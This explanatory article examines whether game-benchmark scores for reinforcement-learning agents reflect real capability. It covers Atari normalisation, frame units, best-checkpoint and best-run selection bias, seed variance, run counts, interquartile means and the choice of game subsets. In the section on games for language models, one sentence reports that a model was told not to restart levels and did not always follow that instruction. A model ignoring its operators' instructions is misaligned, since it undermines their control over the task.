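# Do benchmark scores for game-playing AI agents reflect real capability?

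## What is a game benchmark score, and what choices go into it?

A game benchmark is a fixed set of games that researchers use to measure how well a computer program, called an agent, plays. The agent plays each game many times, and its score is usually the average number of points it earns. Researchers use these scores to rank learning methods against one another and against people.

A score can also go up for reasons other than better play. The people who run the test decide how long the agent trains, how often it may act, which of its many results to publish and whom to compare it with.

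### Learning to play Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each broken brick adds points, and each missed ball costs a life. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues in February 2015, described an agent that learned the game from only the screen, the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left. The agent, called a deep Q-network or DQN, is a neural network that takes in the last four screen images it has seen and estimates, for each action, the points still to come if the agent takes that action now. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally acts at random so that it tries moves it would otherwise never make.

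The agent learns through reinforcement learning, using the points it receives after each action to correct the network's estimates. After an action, the training program takes the points just won and adds the network's highest estimate for the next screen, multiplied by 0.99 so that later points count a little less. It then adjusts the network to narrow the gap between this sum and the estimate the network gave before the action. After millions of these corrections, the estimates are good enough to play by.

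On Breakout, DQN eventually dug a tunnel through the side of the wall and sent the ball behind the wall, where it bounced around and cleared bricks by itself. The network's estimate of future points was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, and rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through.

### Why old Atari games?

DQN played Breakout through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The ALE wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It passes the agent's joystick actions to the game and returns the screen and the change in score. The standard suite has about 60 games. Castro (2025) still counts it among the most used benchmarks in the field in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, although many researchers now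 consider it saturated.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence, meaning whether one method can learn many different tasks without being tailored to each. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party. Independence matters because researchers who write their own test tasks may unintentionally write ones that suit their method. Atari's designers made their games to entertain people and had no learning algorithm to favour.

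Researchers can still fit a method to games that somebody else wrote. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned their agents' settings on only five games, then tested the agents on 50 others picked at random. Without this split, nobody would have noticed that one of their methods, DISCO, which tries to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the rest. According to Castro, the practice has since become less common, and many papers now tune and test on the same games.

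### Episodes, runs and frames

An episode is one play of a game from start to end, and its score is the total points won. A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch, with its own random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training). Two runs of the same program with different seeds produce different agents, sometimes of very different strength. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved at one moment of a run.

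The word "frame" causes more confusion because game frames and agent steps are different units. The emulator produces 60 screen images, or game frames, per second, but agents rarely make decisions that often. With a frame skip of 4, the usual Atari value, the agent picks an action and the emulator holds it for four game frames before the agent picks again. Each decision is one agent step, so the agent takes 15 steps per second.

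Papers use "frame" for both game frames and "training frames", the ones the agent sees and acts on. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two in a short appendix and notes that readers can find it hard to tell which one a paper has counted, although the numbers usually differ by a factor of four.

In the DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues give their training length as 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play. These "frames" were agent steps, each covering four game frames, so DQN trained on 200 million game frames, which take about 38 days to play at 60 per second. A researcher who misread the figure and trained a rival agent for 50 million game frames would give it a quarter of DQN's experience. The "100k" in Atari 100k, a benchmark for agents that learn quickly, also refers to agent steps. Those 100,000 steps cover 400,000 game frames, or just under two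 hours of play.

### The human-normalised score

Raw points mean little across games. Random play earns 1.7 points in Breakout and 12,850 in Atlantis. Researchers therefore rescale each score so that random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

For Breakout, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists scores of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a human tester. An agent that scores 400 is 398.3 points above random play, while the human is 28.8 above it. The agent's margin is therefore about 1,383% of the human's. This ratio compares points and does not mean the agent is fourteen times as skilled as a person. Whether the tester is a good reference for human play is a separate question.

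The formula also produces extreme percentages when the human barely beats random play. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports scores of −16.0 for random play and −14.4 for the human, a gap of only 1.6 points. Normalisation turns DQN's score of −21.6 into −350%, and the −6.4 of Double DQN, a modified version of the same agent, into 600%. A difference of about fifteen points becomes 950 percentage points, whereas in Breakout it would become about 58.

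### One number, from training to the results table

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists DQN's human-normalised score on Breakout as 1,327%. That figure depends on many decisions, most of which Mnih and colleagues describe in their methods section.

The team made some of these choices before training. They chose the agent's settings, such as its learning rate, through an informal search on five games. Breakout was one of the five, so its score comes from a game that was also used to choose the settings. They shrank each screen to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the agent only the actions that each game uses, which for Breakout means four of the console's 18.

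Training ran for 200 million game frames with a frame skip of 4. The program limited every reward to between -1 and 1 so that the same settings would work in games with very different scoring, and it treated each lost life as the end of an episode. Castro varied the frame skip, the set of actions and the rule about lives, and found that each can change DQN's results considerably. Two of the common software libraries end the episode at a lost life by default and two do not, so a researcher can change that rule just by switching libraries.

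After training, researchers have to choose which version of the agent to evaluate. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the DQN team measured the agent regularly during training and used the best version for the final evaluation, and that the original results came from a single run. The chosen version played 30 episodes of at most five minutes each. Every episode began with a random number of idle moves, and the agent acted at random 5% of the time.

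The raw score is the average of those 30 episodes. Turning it into a percentage also requires choosing a human player and a random player to compare it with. The human score came from one professional games tester. The random player picked a new action ten times a second, roughly as fast as a person can press the button. Mnih and colleagues also tried a random player that acts on every frame, which changed DQN's normalised score by more than 5% in only six games, including Breakout.

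Other papers made other choices, and DQN's score on Breakout moved with them:

| Source | How the test ran | Raw score | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Idle moves at the start | not listed here | 1,327% |
| *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Idle moves at the start | 385.5 | 1,333% |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* | Start from positions in a human's game | 303.9 | 1,149% |
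| Machado and colleagues | Average during training, with random repeats of actions | 35.1 | 116% |

The percentages in the second and fourth rows use reference scores of 1.7 and 30.5 in the formula. The third row uses 1.6 and 27.9 because the random player and the human also started partway through a game.

The last row is hard to compare with the others because Machado and colleagues changed many things at once. They used sticky actions, in which the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, so that a memorised sequence of moves fails. They set the frame skip to 5, offered all 18 actions and ignored lost lives. They also trained five separate agents and reported the average of the last 100 training episodes, whereas the DQN team had reported a chosen checkpoint. Under these conditions, DQN averaged 14.2 points in Breakout after 10 million game frames, 75.1 after 50 million,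 57.9 after 100 million and 35.1 after 200 million. Stopping at 50 million would have given a score of 255%, more than twice the final figure. We can't tell from these results how much each change contributed. Breakout is also unusual, because it was one of only three games, along with Gopher and Pong, in which Machado and colleagues saw lower scores than in earlier publications.

Later papers often reuse published scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) takes its random, human and Double DQN scores from the dueling-network paper, and *Rainbow* (2017) lists that paper's score of 385.5 for DQN on Breakout beside its own agent's 417.5. Copying saves weeks of computation, but neighbouring columns of a table may then come from different laboratories that trained and tested their agents differently.

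### Games for language models

Some newer benchmarks test large language models that nobody has trained on the particular game. Such a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, stores its memory and passes on its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the best-known example, a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. For each completed level, the score is a human's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared, so an agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. Reasoning and tool calls inside the model do not count as actions. Restarting a level does, so the score also depends on how restarts are handled. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) left restarts to the controlling software and told the model not to order any itself, an instruction it did not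 always follow.

### Three questions about any score

For Atari agents and language models alike, it helps to keep three questions apart:

- Is the number a fair estimate of what this agent scores?
- Is it comparable with another agent's number?
- Does it show the skill that people take it to show?

A score can be a good estimate of how one trained copy of an agent plays without showing how another copy would score. In Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins, so scores range from −21 to 21. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) retrained five published agents. One of them, STORM, averaged 18.7 over 20 episodes, with a standard deviation of 1.6. That is a good estimate for that trained copy. But it comes from a single training run, and the standard deviation measures only the spread between episodes, so we can't tell from it what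 a second run would score.

Scores are harder to compare. The published figure for STORM was 11.0, well below 18.7. Lu and colleagues include the 11.0 only for reference, because the earlier test may have followed a different protocol. The gap could come from the protocol, chance differences between seeds or some detail of the retraining.

STORM plays Pong well, as its score of 18.7 indicates, but that score is poor evidence that the agent contains an accurate model of the game. STORM learns partly by practising inside a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next. Lu and colleagues froze this model, trained a new player entirely inside it and then tested that player on the real game. It scored −21.0, the worst possible result. With the other four agents, the same procedure lowered the score by 15 to 33 points, and in the predicted screens balls vanished or reversed direction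 for no reason.

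## How much does reporting the best result raise a score?

By the time researchers have trained and tested a game-playing agent, they have many scores to choose from. Best-score reporting means publishing the highest of these scores instead of a typical one. It can happen in four places:

- The best episode is the highest-scoring single play by one trained agent.
- The best checkpoint is the highest-scoring one from a single run.
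- The best run is the highest-scoring one of several.
- The best setting is the learning rate, or other adjustable value, that gave the highest score. Some researchers choose it once for all games, and others choose it again for each game.

How much the published score rises depends on how many results the researcher chose from and how much those results varied.

### The best episode of an early DQN

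The first paper on DQN shows the effect of picking the best episode. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published both the average score and the single best episode of the same agent in seven games:

| Game | Average | Best episode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,184 | 27% |
| Breakout | 168 | 225 | 34% |
| Enduro | 470 | 661 | 41% |
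| Pong | 20 | 21 | 1 point |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 4,500 | 131% |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,740 | 2% |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 1,075 | 85% |

DQN's best episode scored more than twice its average in Q\*bert but only slightly above its average in Seaquest. In Pong, DQN already averaged 20 of a possible 21 points, so its best episode could add at most one point.

Mnih and colleagues included DQN's best episodes to compare it with HNeat, a method that evolves neural networks, because HNeat's scores were single best episodes. HNeat's agents always got the same score when they repeated a game, so their best and average scores were equal. DQN acted at random 5% of the time, so its scores varied. DQN's average is therefore the better match for HNeat's score, and it was still higher in six of the seven games. Using DQN's best episode instead changed the margin. In Q\*bert, DQN led the stronger version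 of HNeat by 152 points on average and by 2,700 points on its best episode.

### Why a maximum is too high

A measured score depends on both skill and luck. Averaging many scores tends to cancel out good and bad luck, but the highest score is the highest partly because of good luck.

The best score tends to be higher when it is picked from more scores. The highest of n independent scores is below a value x only if all n scores are. If each score has probability F(x) of being below x, the highest has probability F(x)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for 5 scores, 1.54 for 10 and 2.75 for 200.

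Suppose two teams train identical agents, whose runs have a mean score of 100% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The first team trains five times and publishes the average, which should be about 100%. The second team also trains five times but publishes its best run, which should be about 100 + 1.16 × 20, or 123%. Readers would see a 23-point gap between two copies of the same method. The second team's published score falls below 100% only if all five runs do, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening.

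| Scores to choose from | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 123% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 145% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 155% |

Real game scores do not always follow a bell curve. An appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* considers errors that are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The expected maximum of m such errors is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.67 for 5 draws and 0.99 for 200, or 1.15 and 1.71 standard deviations. The result for 5 draws is almost the same as for a bell curve, but the result for 200 is much lower because no error can exceed 1. DQN's best episode in Pong reached a similar limit. In other games, a few runs score far above the rest, and choosing the best of many runs can add more than the table suggests.

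That appendix is about how DQN learns, which relies on the network's own highest estimate for the next screen. If Breakout's four actions are all equally good and each estimate is off by up to one point, the highest of the four will be 0.6 points too high on average. In practice, DQN overestimated its future points in all 49 of the paper's games.

### Averages and correlated checkpoints

A checkpoint's score is usually an average over many episodes, so luck affects it much less than it affects a single episode's score. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 20 points, averages of 30 episodes have one of 20/√30, or about 3.7 points. The best score among 50 equally good checkpoints would then be about 8 points too high, compared with 45 points for the best of 50 single episodes.

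Checkpoints from one run are also correlated, because they share a random seed and much of their training. A lucky run raises all of its checkpoints together, so picking the best one gains nothing from that shared luck. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the excess, so the expected best of ten is about 115% instead of 131%.

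An agent's score can differ surprisingly between neighbouring checkpoints. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues found that DQN's average score was very noisy during training. A small change to the network's weights can lead the agent into quite different situations in the game, which changes its score.

### How choosing the best became customary

The most widely adopted choice was to use an agent's best checkpoint. For their main DQN results in 2015, Mnih and colleagues put the best checkpoint through a final test. In some smaller experiments, they removed parts of the agent to see what each contributed. There they tested each agent every 250,000 training frames and reported the highest average score from those tests. Training lasted 10 million frames, so each agent had 40 chances at a high score.

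The Double DQN team tested its agent every million agent steps and kept the best of 50 checkpoints. According to Machado and colleagues, a lot of later work copied this procedure. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) still listed, for each of 49 games, the best score that a faster version of DQN reached in any evaluation period. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues name other papers that reported the highest evaluation score during training, including the Agent57 paper and an earlier paper of Agarwal's own.

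Some researchers selected the best of several whole runs or settings. Agarwal and colleagues give the agent IMPALA as an example of selecting among runs, and Machado and colleagues mention that Jaderberg and colleagues tuned their agent's settings separately for each game.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows selected and unselected results in one chart of learning speed. The paper introduced A3C, a method in which many copies of a player learn in parallel. The researchers trained A3C and three related methods 50 times each, with randomly drawn learning rates, and plotted the average of each method's best five runs. DQN's curve is the average of five runs with one fixed setting and no selection. If the 50 runs of a method had differed only by luck, the best five would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the true mean.

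The real advantage may have been smaller. In a separate chart, the researchers showed A3C's scores for 50 learning rates on five games, and a wide range of rates worked well. In their main comparison on 57 games, they also tested the network from the end of training rather than choosing a checkpoint.

Reporting the best result can also raise the score of a competing method. In their 2013 table, Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa, an older learning method that relied on hand-made descriptions of the screen. They reported Sarsa's score with whichever set of descriptions had worked best.

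### A collapse in Centipede

Choosing the best checkpoint adds luck to a score, and it can also hide what happened later in training. Machado and colleagues plotted learning curves on the shooting game Centipede for DQN and Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, a more recent version of Sarsa that also uses hand-designed features. This version of Sarsa reached a high score early, then became unstable and could no longer play that well. DQN's best score was much lower, but it kept its skill better, despite some drops.

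A table of best checkpoints would put Sarsa far ahead of DQN, but would not show that Sarsa's score later collapsed and finished training far below its peak. Machado and colleagues note that Sarsa also looks much better than DQN when scores are averaged over all of training, despite this collapse. They prefer to average the last training episodes, which does show a late collapse.

Sarsa did play well for a while in this example, so luck is not the main problem. A researcher could have saved the agent at its peak, but someone who trained it for the full period and used the final version would get a much weaker player than the one that earned the best score.

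DQN's scores also collapsed during training in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, as its estimates of future points became far too high, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. The published score tables show little of this, because they report each agent's best checkpoint. Stability was one of Double DQN's main advantages, so reporting the best checkpoints probably made its improvement over DQN look smaller than it was.

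### An old method scored by new rules

The most direct measurement of how much reporting the best result raises a score comes from Atari 100k, a 26-game benchmark for agents that learn quickly. *CURL*, by Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, introduced an agent that learns to recognise altered copies of the same screen image, and reported a 1.2-fold improvement over earlier methods on this benchmark. One of those methods was DER, a version of the Rainbow agent adapted to learn from little data.

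CURL's published score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. Agarwal and colleagues trained another method, DER, and scored it both with an ordinary test after training and by CURL's procedure. Under CURL's procedure, DER scored far above CURL's published result. Their chart gives no exact values, but they reported that changing the procedure moved the score by more than the actual difference between the two methods.

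They also trained both agents 100 times per game and tested them in the same way after training. The median human-normalised score across the games was roughly 19% for DER and 10% for CURL. The published scores had put CURL ahead of DER, the older method.

Part of DER's lead over CURL's published score may come from a changed setting. In Agarwal and colleagues' own version of DER, the agent adds up actual points over 10 steps instead of 20 before it relies on its own estimate, which may have made DER stronger than the original. But this can't explain why the same version scored so much higher by CURL's procedure than in the ordinary test.

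CURL's results were based on 20 runs, more than almost any other paper on this benchmark used at the time. Extra runs make the average more precise, but if each run's score is the highest of its ten evaluations, the average will still be too high.

#### SUNRISE and the dummy setting

SUNRISE, which trains several networks together, had a different advantage. Its developers tried eight combinations of settings, with three runs each, and reported the best combination separately for every game. Each published score therefore came from three of 24 runs.

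Agarwal and colleagues imitated this procedure with DER, varying a dummy setting that had no effect on the agent. The eight combinations were therefore equivalent, and any gain from picking the best one was luck. That gain was large enough to account for much of SUNRISE's published lead over DER, though the rest may reflect a real improvement.

Eight identical settings can produce such a gain by chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 11.5. The best of eight such averages lies about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it about 16 points too high. Because the researcher picks the best setting separately for each game, almost all of these errors are upward and don't cancel out across the benchmark.

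Choosing one combination for all 26 games would inflate the score much less. If the games vary by similar amounts, the average over 26 games and three runs has a standard deviation of only about 2.3 points, so the best of eight combinations would score about 3 points too high.

### Is it wrong to publish the best agent?

A good argument for choosing the best checkpoint is that it is a real agent. Someone who wants a strong Breakout player has no reason to use the last checkpoint if an earlier one plays better.

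The selected checkpoint's score should come from new episodes, because the episodes that led to its selection were probably luckier than usual. The new episodes played no part in the choice, so their average score is an unbiased estimate of how well that agent plays. Machado and colleagues recommend this second, independent test and credit the dueling-network paper with having done one.

Suppose a run has ten checkpoints whose true strength averages 100%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck in the test has a standard deviation of another 10 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 14. If strength and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve, the winning checkpoint will average about 122% in the first test and about 111% in a second test on new episodes. Half of its original lead over the average was luck, which doesn't carry over to the second test.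 The other half remains because the checkpoint really is better than most of the others.

Double DQN uses a similar idea during training. One network picks the action and an older copy of it estimates the action's value, so an error that makes an action look attractive is less likely to also inflate its estimated value. The separation is incomplete because the two networks are related. With the same settings as DQN, Double DQN still raised the median normalised score over 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%.

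The main DQN results and the Double DQN results came from a final test after the selection. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) took its scores directly from the best evaluation period and lists them in a table next to DQN's published scores. The newer program therefore probably has a small advantage in that comparison.

A second test measures how good the chosen agent is, but not what its training method usually produces. To learn that, researchers have to train again from scratch, and the next section covers how many times. In the example above, a checkpoint picked at random from a new run would score about 100% on average, not 111%.

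Agarwal and colleagues argue that training several agents and keeping the best is a different method from training one. They are answering a defense people sometimes give for reporting the best run, which is that anyone who needs a good agent could select one this way. If A stands for training once, they call training N times and keeping the winner A^N. A researcher who has trained N agents has run A^N only once, and would have to repeat the whole batch several times to learn what it usually produces. A^N also needs N times as much training. At the usual 200 million game frames per run, choosing the best of five takes a billion frames.

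Even if everyone published the best of five runs, the comparison would still be uneven, because taking the maximum favors methods whose results vary more. Suppose two methods both average 100%, with standard deviations of 10 and 30 points. Their best-of-five scores would average about 112% and 135%. Someone who can train only once would do equally well on average with either method, but would have a smaller risk of a bad result with the one whose published score is lower.

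## How many runs and which games does a fair comparison need?

Averaging all the runs avoids the upward bias of picking the best one, but the average still depends on the number of runs and the choice of games. Either can make the weaker of two methods score higher.

### Why two runs of the same method differ

An agent starts with random network weights and takes some random actions during training. Small early differences between runs can grow because an agent learns only from the screens it reaches. In one run, the agent may find a good tactic by chance and practise it for the rest of training, while in another it never finds that tactic.

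*On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists separate scores for five runs of one method. In the maze game Alien, the runs scored 570, 808, 814, 1,194 and 1,388 points, so the best score was more than twice the worst. In the shooting game Assault, the method's runs all scored between 1,215 and 1,450.

Using the same random seed every time doesn't solve the problem, because even perfectly repeatable runs don't show how a method performs with other seeds. A fixed seed can make runs repeatable. In *GzDRL* (2026), a drone simulator designed for repeatability, five runs with one seed produced learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely. But ordinary graphics processors add randomness that the seed does not control. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the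 paired scores were only weakly correlated.

The best-known demonstration of how much seeds matter comes from robot control. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a standard method called TRPO ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different methods, one clearly better than the other, and a statistical test found the difference significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

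There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and Henderson and colleagues show only one of them. Their experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often this happens.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) took up the obvious next question. The answer depends on statistical power, which is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the runs of two methods follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, and their true averages differ by Δ. A textbook approximation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, is:

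runs per method ≈ 16 × (σ / Δ)²

If σ is 20 percentage points, each method needs about 16 runs to detect a gap of 20 points and about 64 to detect a gap of 10, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Real game scores are less regular than this calculation assumes. In most of the games on which Agarwal and colleagues tested DER, the scores were lopsided, included extreme values or clustered around more than one level.

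### One game can dominate an average

Most papers combine many games into one score, which reduces noise but can let one very high score dominate the average. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which scored 400 points (1,383%) in Breakout, gets 5,000 in Seaquest, a submarine game. Lu and colleagues list Seaquest reference scores of 68.4 for random play and 42,054.7 for the human, so 5,000 points is only 12%. The agent's average across the two games is still about 697%.

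That average makes the agent look seven times as good as a person, although it plays one of the two games far worse than a person does. The average also weights progress badly, since doubling the Seaquest score to 10,000 would raise it by about 6 percentage points, while four more points in Breakout would raise it by about 7.

A single game can also raise an agent's mean score substantially on larger benchmarks. On a 55-game version of the Atari benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 5,000% in James Bond, which adds more than 90 percentage points to each agent's mean.

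A few of the 26 games in Atari 100k can greatly change an agent's mean score. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of a strong agent called BBF into one larger agent, MeanQ-BBF. Averaging the normalised scores from their table puts MeanQ-BBF about 3 percentage points ahead of BBF. Leaving out Breakout, where MeanQ-BBF did much worse, increases the lead to about 24 points. Also leaving out its three biggest gains (James Bond, Demon Attack and Up'n Down) reduces the lead to about 2 points. Feigenbaum and colleagues avoid this problem by using the interquartile mean instead.

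### A hundred runs of five methods

The older solution is to report the median, the score of the middle game when the games are ranked by score. An extreme score in one game can't move it far. But the median doesn't reflect most of the results, so an agent could score zero in almost half the games without changing it.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how reliable these medians are. Besides DER and CURL, they ran three other influential methods (OTR, DrQ and SPR) 100 times on each game. Each run's score was its average over 100 episodes after training. Most earlier papers on this benchmark used three or five runs per game, and a few used 10 or 20.

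They then used these runs to simulate small studies. For example, they randomly drew five of the 100 runs for each game, calculated the median across games, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each draw represents a result that another laboratory could have published about the same method.

The medians varied so much that many of the published comparisons were unreliable. For example, DER was probably better than OTR, although OTR's published scores were higher. Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed at 50 to 100, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough.

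Another test compared SPR with an imaginary method whose scores were SPR's raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even when SPR was compared with itself, two medians from 100 runs each could differ by 20%.

#### Why small samples bias the median

A median from few runs is also biased, so it is wrong on average as well as noisy. Suppose an agent always scores 20% in one game and 100% in another, and scores either 0% or 60% in a third, with equal probability. Its true average in the third game is 30%, which is also the true median across the three games. With one run per game, the median is 20% half the time and 60% the other half, which averages 40%. With four runs per game, the expected median is 32.5%, and it approaches 30% as the number of runs grows.

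SPR's expected median score from five runs differed from the one from 100 runs by about 3 percentage points. This bias was about 36% of SPR's apparent gain over a version of DrQ with standard settings for random actions, which averaged about 8 points. The size and direction of the bias depend on the method, so using the same number of runs for both methods doesn't cancel it out.

### The interquartile mean and its confidence interval

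Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores. An invented agent with two runs on each of four games shows how it works:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 110% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 1,120% | 595% |

The mean of the four game averages is 185%, mostly because of one run in game D. Their median is 60%, halfway between the averages for games B and C. The interquartile mean is the average of the individual scores left after removing the lowest and highest quarters. Removing 10, 20, 110 and 1,120 from the eight scores leaves 40, 50, 60 and 70, which average 55%.

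A confidence interval shows how much such a number might change with new runs. The bootstrap method estimates this by treating the existing runs as if they represented all the runs that could have happened. For each game, a computer draws as many scores as there were runs, and it may draw the same score more than once. One draw might give 10 and 40 for game A, 60 and 60 for B, 50 and 110 for C, and 70 and 70 for D. The interquartile mean of this new table is 60%. The computer repeats this thousands of times, sorts the results and removes the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining results is a 95% confidence interval.

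With two runs on each of four games, there are only 256 equally likely draws, so it is possible to work through all of them:

| Summary | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 185% | 45% to 325% |
| Median of the game averages | 60% | 37.5% to 85% |
| Interquartile mean | 55% | 40% to 80% |

The interquartile mean has the narrowest interval. On the real Atari 100k data, its advantage over the median was larger. Agarwal and colleagues found that SPR's expected median changed by 5 percentage points between 3 and 100 runs, while its expected interquartile mean changed by only 0.6.

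A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by training DER another 100 times, drawing small sets from all 200 runs, and counting how often a set's interval contained the 200-run result. With ten runs per game, the intervals worked well for both the median and the interquartile mean. With three, they were too narrow, so the intervals in the invented example probably are too. An interval for one game's average needs at least 20 to 30 runs, because it uses only that game's runs.

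Intervals are most useful when they show that a result is undecided. On one robot-walking task, Henderson and colleagues found that ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG, but the interval for that difference ran from −81% to 112%. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because more runs can reveal a difference. Agarwal and colleagues could not establish that SPR beats DER on Atari 100k with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it does.

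### How the choice of games changes the winner

The bootstrap described above accounts for chance differences between runs but treats the games as fixed. When Agarwal and colleagues also drew the games at random, the intervals became much wider. A method's score varies so much between games that a different selection could give a very different result.

Castro showed that the ranking of two agents can depend on which Atari games are used to compare them. He compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN. He trained each agent five times per game and calculated their interquartile means, with confidence intervals, on different subsets of the games.

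#### The lesson of Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze and rarely earns points. DQN's occasional random actions almost never lead to a reward. Researchers therefore invented exploration bonuses, which give the agent extra reward during training for reaching unfamiliar situations. One type estimates the number of times, N, that the agent has seen a similar screen and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N. Published scores rose from 6,600 to 14,000 points and beyond, and researchers took this as progress in exploration.

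*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) added four of these bonuses to the same Rainbow agent and trained each version five times per game. On Montezuma's Revenge, three of the four averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the version that explored only through random actions. But on six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses brought no visible improvement, and on one of them, Gravitar, the random-action version did clearly better.

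Over the full set of 60 games, none of the bonuses gave a meaningful improvement. Methods that did better on Montezuma's Revenge even tended to do worse elsewhere. A few of the scores after 50 million frames show how easily a selection could favour either side:

| Game | Random actions only | With a count-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 |
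| Battle Zone | 30,960 | 16,167 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 4.6 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues had followed the custom of tuning exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which might have made agents explore too much in other games. They then retuned two of the bonuses on five different games. Scores on those five games improved, but the overall conclusion stayed the same. The bonuses may also add less to Rainbow because it already replays rare and surprising experiences more often, and so needs less help finding them. They could still be valuable for a simpler agent.

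Testing on Montezuma's Revenge alone is enough to support a claim to have solved that game, but a high score there isn't enough to show that an agent explores better in general.

#### Can a few games stand in for all of them?

Training on every game takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a subset. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for subsets that predict an agent's median score over 57 games. They collected published results for 62 methods and searched every possible group of five games. The best group was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. It predicted the full median with a typical error of about 10%.

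The seven games of the first DQN paper did much worse, with an error of about 39%. Name This Game did better on its own, at 27%. The seven did poorly partly because they include Pong, where most methods easily reach the maximum score, so it barely separates them.

Even a well-chosen subset of games can rank two similar agents in the wrong order. Rainbow's full median is 227% and that of another agent, IQN, is 237%, but the five-game estimates are 225% for Rainbow and 215% for IQN. Aitchison and colleagues also prove that no subset can detect every improvement, because two agents that score the same in all the chosen games will have equal subset scores even if one is better in a game outside the subset.

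### One summary or 26 separate results?

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a single summary score, even a carefully calculated one. Agarwal and colleagues want better summaries, and suggest the optimality gap alongside the interquartile mean. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of 100%. It gives no credit for scores above 100%, so gains beyond that level in Breakout can't offset failures in Seaquest. They also recommend performance profiles, charts that show what share of runs score above each threshold. In one such chart, IQN did better than Rainbow at thresholds above 200% and worse below, a difference that a single average would not show.

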